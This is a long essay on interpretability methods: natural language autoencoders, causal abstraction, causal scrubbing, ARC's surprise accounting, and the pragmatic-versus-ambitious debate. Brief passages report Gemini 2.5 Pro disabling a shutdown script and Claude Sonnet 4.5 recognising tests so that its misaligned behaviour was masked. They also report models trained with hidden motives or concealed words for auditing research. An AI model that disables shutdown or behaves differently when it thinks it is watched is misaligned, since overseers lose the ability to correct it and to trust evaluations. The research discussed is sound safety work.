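Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the patient is left-handed" whenever a state came from a report of a smooth margin. The reconstructor would learn to turn that sentence into a smooth-margin state, and both would get a high reward. The doctor, reading it, would conclude that left-handedness had something to do with the diagnosis. The test in the Dallas experiment didn't depend on a second model trained to interpret the explanation. If the "Texas" features had represented something else, replacing them with "California" features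 would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

Zhang and Turner (2026) showed in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* that the problem occurs in practice. They trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the usual way and another that started from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims about the text implausible. Even the normal NLA made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% as training continued.

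Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner ended every starting summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 rounds of training, because a sentence that is always the same doesn't help the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can survive, perhaps partly because the reconstruction depends mostly on the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted that token correctly, and an NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

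Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet another model could use these descriptions alone to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information about the state, even though the text doesn't support most of their claims. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or the training.

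### A test with one false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft, October 2026) tests the objection most directly. It uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to check whether the reconstructor, which captures the verbalizer's tendencies better than any human reader could, can be used to distinguish a true account from a false one. The reconstructor turns each candidate account into a state, and the account whose state is closer to the real state is taken as true.

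The original account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the original, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", which misstated the topic of the user's question. The original won only 60.2% of comparisons against these altered accounts. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

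In a further test, the reconstructor had to match each account to one of 40 states. It correctly matched 95.0% of the original accounts and 94.9% of those with a false claim. Passing this test was therefore almost no evidence that all of an account's claims were true.

The reconstructed state is typically about 22 degrees away from the real one. Adding a false claim to an account increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording an account without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

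Denamganaï has to assume that the original account was true, which weakens the result. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for this same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted. If a claim was already false before it was edited, the test compared one falsehood with another, and we should expect a result near 50% even from a reconstructor that could distinguish true claims from false ones. The 60.2% may therefore understate the reconstructor's ability. The near-identical matching rates don't have this problem, since they show only that changing a claim hardly affected identification. Denamganaï also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model was planning or computing, which are the ones we would want an NLA for.

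### Reading for themes

The developers accept that NLA descriptions contain many false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, advises readers to look for themes rather than trust single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods. Some evidence supports this advice. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

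NLAs can help an investigator when used in this way. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku with a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement, though from a low base, and an auditor can check false leads and discard them.

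Reading for themes helps less with a choice between two tokens. The theme of the doctor's case might be "medical report, diagnosis expected", which raises the logits of both "benign" and "malignant", so its effect mostly cancels when we compare them. The smooth margin is the detail that separates the two tokens, and NLAs are least reliable on details. In the rigged tool case, the NLA did suggest which of two numbers the model had favoured and why, but the researchers still needed the attribution graph to confirm it.

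### Attempts to improve the descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made three main changes to the method in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their verbalizer receives states from 28 layers instead of one, and also a weighted mixture of states from earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model also rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. With these changes, checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The judge has to be added late because the verbalizer learned to be vague when the researchers used it throughout training.

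Results on most of their other tests also improved. Even the ordinary NLA's text could contain information that the target model failed to report. Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own internal states than from the essay itself. This is probably the most encouraging result for a defender of plain words, since it suggests that a translation can reveal more than the model's own answer.

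In the test closest to the question of why a model chose one answer over another, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the misleading mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the NLA's text alone. Neither the new inputs nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the judge's accuracy. They also cite other work in which NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

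One possible reason is that the information isn't in the state. A state comes from a single run, but whether the mark made a difference also depends on what happens in a second run without it. Even a perfect English translation of the first state might leave out the comparison that Woodward's account of causes requires.

Lek and colleagues found a different gap in the reward. When every state has length 1, the lowest expected error for a description is

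2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of all the states that the description fits. Suppose there are four equally likely states, pointing north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them, but east and west average to zero, as do all four together. The error stays at 2, and the verbalizer gains nothing by being informative. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the state. If the blurred copy could be either north or east, "east or west" settles the matter and earns a reward. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour false wording, because it too measures how well the text predicts the state.

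An NLA could also describe the difference between two states, which would be closer to a contrastive answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with their original versions. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models, and further training on differences improved the results. For the doctor's two reports, the same approach would describe what changed inside the model when "smooth" became "irregular". Li and colleagues found lower scores for differences than for whole states, which suggests that this will be harder than describing either state alone.

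### Whether the cause reaches the explanation

A model that names the right cause of its answer may still have guessed. Eftekharizadeh proposes a stricter standard for claims that a model's explanation draws on what produced its answer. The cause must also influence the computation that produces the explanation, and that influence must depend on what the cause is. In the experiment with the expert, which option the expert named would have to affect the run in which the model explains itself, other than through the answer already in the prompt.

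According to Eftekharizadeh, none of the three kinds of evidence that researchers usually offer for such a link is enough. They may find that a few components account for most of an effect, but those components may matter for producing any fluent text. They may find that moving internal states from the answering run into the explaining run changes the output, but almost any foreign state can disturb a run. Or they may find that they can read the cause from the model's states, but a model may represent something without using it.

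The remedy is to repeat each intervention with a control that matches it as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause. Only the excess counts:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal states that tracked the expert's choice almost perfectly. Intervening on it had a clear effect on the explanation run, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. So if the real direction shifted a logit difference, most of that shift would have nothing to do with what the expert said.

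None of the tests on the three main models met the standard. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the comparison wasn't fair because the real intervention and its control had changed the states by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a connection between the cause and the explanations was "not established", because the cause could still have influenced them by a route that nobody tested.

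The standard concerns where an explanation came from, and an explanation can be true without meeting it. Suppose a colleague runs the doctor's two reports through the model and tells her that it emitted "benign" because the margin was smooth. The two runs support that explanation, even though it didn't come from the model. The standard matters when the model's own explanation is her only evidence. Even if the model gives the right reason, she needs grounds to think that it would have given a different one if the cause had been different.

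## Two standards for how much an explanation must account for

An edited prompt, an attribution graph and an English sentence each leave something out. Whether that matters depends on how much an explanation must account for, and researchers disagree about this even when they want the same kind of explanation.

Some people apply a strict standard, treating an explanation as a hypothesis that should imply the model's behaviour, and any behaviour it doesn't imply remains unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations in the field to be causal and falsifiable. Others apply a practical standard, by which an explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or fixing a failure.

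### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a small network adds x, y and z, and somebody proposes that it first adds x and y and then adds z. To test this, we have to find the supposed partial sum inside the network, say in one group of neurons, and see whether those neurons behave as a partial sum would. We can't test it by checking the network's totals, because they are the same whichever pair it adds first.

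Atticus Geiger and colleagues used an example like this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to introduce a test called an interchange intervention. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 6. We then run it on 4, 7 and 9 and record the state of the neurons. Finally, we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite the neurons with the recorded state. If they carry x + y, the network should now add 11 to 3 and output 14, which is the wrong answer for both inputs. Other hypotheses about the neurons predict other outputs:

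| What the neurons carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| All three numbers | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the prediction was right. If the prediction is always right, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model whose variables stand for parts of the network and respond to interventions as those parts do.

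Swapping "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar test, with "Sacramento" as the expected output instead of 14. It was less demanding, though, because the model could still emit "Sacramento" despite a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", whereas a second route carrying part of x + y would pull the adding network's output away from 14. To test a language model as precisely, we would have to predict the logit difference after the swap. We would also have to limit the search for the right neurons, since almost any hypothesis can pass if we have enough freedom in choosing which neurons to swap.

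### Scrambling what shouldn't matter

Interchange interventions test the variables in a hypothesis. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method called causal scrubbing that also tests whether anything else matters.

If a group of neurons carries only x + y, its state for the input 1, 2, 3 should be interchangeable with its state for 3, 0, 8, since both have a partial sum of 3. The researcher therefore replaces the first state with the second. In the same run, the part that supposedly carries z gets its state from another input in which z is 3, and each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets its state from a random input. If the hypothesis is right and leaves nothing out, the network still outputs 6.

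Real hypotheses rarely pass perfectly, so researchers measure how much of the network's performance survives:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss after scrubbing) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the loss measures how bad the outputs are, and the baseline is the loss when the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs. If the baseline is 4, the original loss is 1 and the loss after scrubbing is 1.6, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

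However, a vague hypothesis can get a perfect score. If somebody claims only that the whole network adds the three numbers, they haven't identified any part of it as irrelevant, so there is nothing to scramble and the score is 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is also simpler than the network, and we need a way to measure how much simpler it is.

### Shorter proofs

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues measured it by the length of a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained a small transformer to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways.

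The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported this work, describes the range of proofs in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The longest proof runs the network on every possible input and gives its exact accuracy. If the input were four numbers between 0 and 63, that would take nearly 17 million runs. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy can't be below 0%. The proofs in between use some of the network's structure. For example, if we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can cover many inputs with one argument. Better understanding should therefore give us a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

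A proof is hard to fudge, but ARC thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every possible interaction between the parts, even interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and these allowances add up. In the experiments, the best available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter.

The underlying difficulty is proving that a pattern doesn't exist. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but nobody has proved it. ARC would accept this informal argument as what it calls a heuristic explanation. This is a best guess that people make by assuming there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and it may change if somebody finds more. ARC wrote one for the network that Gross and colleagues studied, and its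 estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

### Counting the surprise

A heuristic explanation can be better or worse without being valid or invalid, so ARC needed another way to grade it. Its method, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

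Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The first counts the facts that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how improbable the behaviour remains given those facts. An outcome of probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that take the same eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

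| What we point out | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the final gate takes 1 bit and cuts the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern in the NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to describe. It makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The last 7 bits describe the seven pairs of AND and OR gates. Together, these facts imply that the two halves always give opposite answers,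 so one of them is TRUE whatever the inputs are, and the final OR gate outputs TRUE.

"It always outputs TRUE" is a much shorter description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain anything about the circuit. To reduce the unexplained bits in ARC's sense, we have to derive the behaviour from the gates. A long explanation can still be the best one. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table of them may have the lowest total, and ARC would then accept the table as an explanation.

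The method also gives a criterion for when to stop looking for structure. In the example, the designer chose the gates in one half at random and built the other half as its opposite, so we shouldn't expect to find any more structure. For a trained network, ARC considers the network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

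### What ARC has managed to explain

Very few networks have been explained to this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood, in about 40 bits |
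| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

To explain the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network's output changes at a constant rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing two coefficients in each of four regions took 4 more. In the other two regions, the coefficients had to agree to about 1 part in 2,048, which took 11 bits per region. The researchers used these facts to calculate an error rate very close to the measured one.

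The researchers also found that some neurons in the network with 432 weights track the largest number so far, while others track the largest number when one position is left out. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that was 99% accurate, although it had more neurons than the trained one. Most circuit research would count this as a success. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones or control their approximation errors, and so couldn't derive the trained network's accuracy.

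ARC now puts more of its effort into a goal it considers easier, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The goal is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as we could by running it on random inputs for the same computing time. This would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10^18 random inputs to measure how often that happens. If we knew the three conditions, we could estimate each one's probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results.

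ARC expects an explanation that supports such estimates to be a formal object for an algorithm to use. People don't need to understand it, and it may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. This differs sharply from the view that an explanation should be a statement in plain words.

The results so far are for much simpler systems than language models. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, with random weights. For wide networks, the method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. ARC has also started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so we can't yet judge from these results how well the approach would explain something a model learned in training.

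### Answers that depend on who is asking

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. To identify the question, we need to know the fact to be explained, the alternatives the asker has in mind, and what kind of factor they would accept as relevant. The context usually settles the last two. Van Fraassen would therefore have objected to the idea that an explanation can be complete in itself.

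He quotes an example of a road death from another philosopher, N. R. Hanson. A physician would give the cause as haemorrhage, a lawyer as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a fault in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. These answers don't contradict one another, and adding the shrubs to the physician's answer wouldn't improve it.

Lipton and van Fraassen both made the explanation depend on the alternative, but van Fraassen made it depend on the interests behind the question too. When a doctor asks why a model emitted "benign" rather than "malignant", she probably wants to know about something in the report that she can check. An engineer may want to know which component to repair, and a lawyer may want to know what the developer trained the model on. An attribution graph could be a good answer to the engineer's question without answering the doctor's.

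Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on what can count as relevant. On his view, if someone's interests make the positions of the planets relevant, those positions explain why President Kennedy died on the day he did. Similarly, a user may be satisfied with a language model's own account of its reasons, though Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert's opinion showed how wrong such an account can be. A practical standard therefore needs a test other than whether the answer satisfies the person who asked.

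### Judging explanations by tasks

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place van Fraassen's work among the precursors of what researchers now call pragmatic interpretability. The best-known statement of that programme is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025. They had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but were disappointed by their own and others' progress. They now judge a method by whether it succeeds at a measurable task that stands in for a larger AI safety goal, and they try the simplest methods first.

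In one of their cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They ended their investigation there, without examining the model's internal states.

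By ARC's standard, they explained almost nothing, since they can't derive the behaviour from the model's weights. But they wanted to know whether the behaviour was a sign of bad intentions or had an innocent cause. The fact that a clearer instruction reliably removes it is good evidence on that question.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release are another example. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's internal states, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal states into features much as transcoders do, did no better despite years of research on them. Google DeepMind points out that the researchers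 had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, but that it was enough to repair the test.

Understanding can itself be the task, as when a researcher predicts which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or tries to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues insist that the evidence should include something besides the field's own concepts. They would be more impressed by an intervention that changes how often the model attempts blackmail than by a feature that appears to represent being tested.

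They came to this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's internal states. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had expected classifiers built on readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly turned out to be false.

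According to Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, finding 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be enough to be useful if other safety methods fill the gaps. This may well be right for monitoring a model, but when explaining a single token, the missing 10% could include the concept that caused the model to emit that token rather than another.

A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a different worry, that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues allow curiosity-driven research but recommend a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researcher should look for a task to confirm the findings.

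### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for mechanisms is probably a mistake. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions, and we usually understand them better by studying larger patterns.

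They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If we could compress the model's behaviour that far, they suggest, we could also have built a much smaller model. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation will tend to leave those cases out.

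They also argue from the field's record. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, then found that those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them for purposes such as making models more honest, without working out the steps of the computation.

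The argument from size is strong against anyone who hopes to explain everything a model does in a paragraph, but much weaker against explanations of a single token, because most of what the model has learned doesn't affect whether it emits "benign" or "malignant" after a particular report. The argument also counts against the alternative its proponents recommend, since a direction that represents honesty is tiny compared with the model and will have exceptions too.

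The record also supports a narrower conclusion. The claims about BERT and Chinchilla ran into trouble when tested on new data, which could be a reason to give up on such claims but could equally be a reason to test them more strictly before believing them. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability close to nonexistent in May 2025, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 later that year was useful. That work relied on a direction in the model's internal states rather than a mechanism, though, so they could fairly claim it as support for their view.

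### Failures in rare cases

Defenders of the strict standard can agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott about exceptions but draw the opposite conclusion. If simple explanations leave out the dangerous cases, an explanation that works most of the time may fail just when someone needs it.

Suppose the doctor concludes that her model follows the description of the margin, then checks 1,000 reports and finds no exceptions. If the model departs from the rule once in 10,000 reports, she had a 90% chance of finding none. A hospital that processes 100,000 reports a year would get about ten exceptions a year. ARC would not let her infer anything about other reports from these 1,000 alone. Michael Winer's rule for ARC's research, which *ARC's research agenda* quotes, is never to assume that the behaviour we haven't seen resembles the behaviour we have. To generalise, she needs a reason based on the model's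 structure.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by an OpenAI researcher, compares the practical approach with fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but we have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working if we understand why it works.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about what experiments can support. If we change a model's internal state and it then refuses harmful requests, we have learned that the change affects refusal under the conditions we tested. We haven't shown that we found the mechanism for refusal, or that the change will still work when users find new ways around the model's safeguards.

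Nanda and colleagues recognise the danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes down that it is going to lie. The detector could do very well on a test and miss any deception that matters. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which success at a task might not mean progress towards the goal it stands for. That is sensible, but it protects only against failures that somebody thinks of. ARC's plan, as of June 2026, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would cover failures that nobody had thought of, if ARC could do it for a language model.

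### Whether the strict standard can guide research

The practical side can reply that a standard nothing meets can't guide anyone. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the strongest metrics score every current technique at exactly zero. A comment on the post goes further, arguing that full human understanding is unattainable. To be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, we would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong, and no person can take in that much detail.

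The post proposes using weaker metrics for now and strengthening them as results improve. Its author cites progress since 2022, when researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 Small chooses between two people's names. The author's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits had to pass a slightly harder ablation test. But the team trained new models to have simpler circuits, so it is not yet known whether the approach will work on existing models.

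This is a reasonable reply, because a strict standard can guide research if it gives credit for partial success. But the credit may come very late. In ARC's circuit, the pattern of the NOT gates makes up 15 of the 23 bits in the final explanation, but noticing it lowered the total surprise by only 0.08 bits. The next 7 bits of the explanation lowered it by 84 bits. A researcher who went by the score alone would have had little reason to continue after noticing the NOT gate pattern, despite having found most of the explanation.

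Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer something of a compromise. Like ARC, they measure both the length of an explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model actually does. But the user decides how accurate the explanation has to be, and the method looks for the simplest one that is accurate enough, rather than minimising the total length. The accuracy requirement applies to every component that the explanation covers, so getting the final output right is not enough. The user also chooses the inputs on which accuracy matters. Gauderis and colleagues accept that how complex an explanation is depends on who is reading it, which fits van Fraassen's view of explanation.

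### One token under each standard

By the practical standard, the doctor's edited prompt is enough if she only wants to know what led the model to write "benign" in this report. If she wants to know whether to rely on the model for the next thousand reports, she has to test her explanation on other reports.

Oddly, surprise accounting can favor recording a single token over explaining it. If "benign" and "malignant" were equally likely, learning that the model emitted "benign" would give us 1 bit of information. Even if all the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely, it would give us only about 16. If a researcher explains the token with facts about the weights that take 30 bits to state, the explanation uses more bits than it could save.

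The same facts can be worth stating if they apply to many reports. Suppose they are used to predict the model's choice between the two words in 1,000 reports, with 95% confidence each time, and 950 of the predictions are right. Without the facts, 1,000 bits are unexplained. With them, each correct prediction leaves 0.07 bits unexplained and each wrong one leaves 4.3, for a total of about 286. Adding the 30 bits needed to state the facts brings the total to 316. The 50 wrong predictions account for about 216 of those bits, so the researcher could improve the explanation most by finding out what those cases have in common.

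On the strict standard, we explain a token by explaining a general behaviour of the model and showing that the token is an instance of it. The researcher can still test the explanation on the doctor's own report. She could copy the internal state that supposedly carries "smooth margin" from the run on that report into a run on the report with the irregular margin, and predict the new logit difference between "benign" and "malignant". If she predicts 2 and gets 0.5, she is right that the model still favours "benign", but the difference is only a quarter of what she predicted. The doctor could reasonably ignore that error, but an engineer who planned to edit the state would need to account for it.

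## Whether there is one correct explanation

Suppose two researchers disagree about how the doctor's model got from "irregular margin" to "malignant". One thinks it went through "suspicious growth", and the other thinks it used a general link between "irregular" and bad news. Each researcher tests their account by copying internal states between runs, and both accounts correctly predict every output. The accounts conflict, so passing these tests doesn't show that either describes what the model did.

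Joshi and colleagues think that evidence identifies a set of explanations, which only further tests can narrow, though people who trace circuits often write as if every behaviour had a single discoverable mechanism. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, until a test with a magnet shows that one is magnetised. The same applies to replacement models, the readable copies that researchers study in place of the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that if we judge a copy by its outputs, any two mechanisms with the same outputs in our tests count as equally faithful.

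### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations can pass the same tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

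They first searched for circuits by trying every way of deleting neurons and connections and running what remained. They found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, with some levels of activity standing for "true" and others for "false", and kept a reading only if the gates fitted together at every step. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, or more than 45,000 in total across all the circuits.

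They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. They swapped states between runs to search the network for neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

An even smaller, invented network shows how the same neurons can be interpreted in opposite ways. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and two neurons, M and N. M adds the inputs. N adds them and subtracts 0.5, but outputs 0 if the result is negative. The network's output is 3M − 4N, and anything above 0.5 counts as true.

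| x, y | M | N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count M as true from 1 upwards and N as true only at 1.5, then M means "at least one input is 1", N means "both inputs are 1", and the network computes "M and not N". We could instead count M as true only at 2 and N as true from 0.5 upwards. Then M means "both", N means "at least one", and the network computes "N and not M". Both readings are correct for all four inputs, but they swap the meanings of M and N.

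We can distinguish the two readings of M by changing its value. If we run the network on 0, 0 but set M to 2, its value for 1, 1, the output is 6, which counts as true. We should expect true if M means "at least one" and false if it means "both". M and N have three possible values each, which makes nine combinations. Reading M as "at least one" predicts the output correctly for all nine, while reading it as "both" does so only for the three that occur without any intervention.

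Many of the 45,000 readings might fail a test like this, since Méloux and colleagues didn't require them to pass swap tests. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed those tests.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation was correct. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

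Some of these explanations don't really compete, however. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if one neuron passes its value unchanged to another in the next layer, swapping the value at either neuron can have the same effect, and both do carry the value. The circuit test also deletes the rest of the network, so it finds parts that could compute XOR on their own, which may not be the parts that determined the output in the full network. These objections reduce the counts, but they don't show that only one explanation would be left.

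The implications for language models are unclear. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, so it may have less room for competing explanations than its size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

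### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers rarely expect a variable to correspond to a single neuron in a language model. They usually translate a layer's state into new coordinates, swap one or more of these between runs, and translate the result back. The translation is called an alignment map. If the swaps have the effects that an algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

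Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

Take the network that adds three numbers, and the claim that it first computes x + y. The proof builds a map that makes the claim pass at a given layer, whatever the network really does:

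1. We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, so ordinary runs produce only as many states as such a list can hold. A coordinate that can be any real number has more possible values than that. The map can therefore give each state a code in which every single coordinate identifies the whole input. If we know the input, we know x + y, so any coordinate we choose "carries" x + y.
2. Swapping a coordinate between two runs creates a mixed code that didn't come from any ordinary run. We are still free to decide which state it translates back into. If the algorithm predicts 14 after the swap, we choose an unused state from which the later layers output 14.
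3. We repeat this for each layer.

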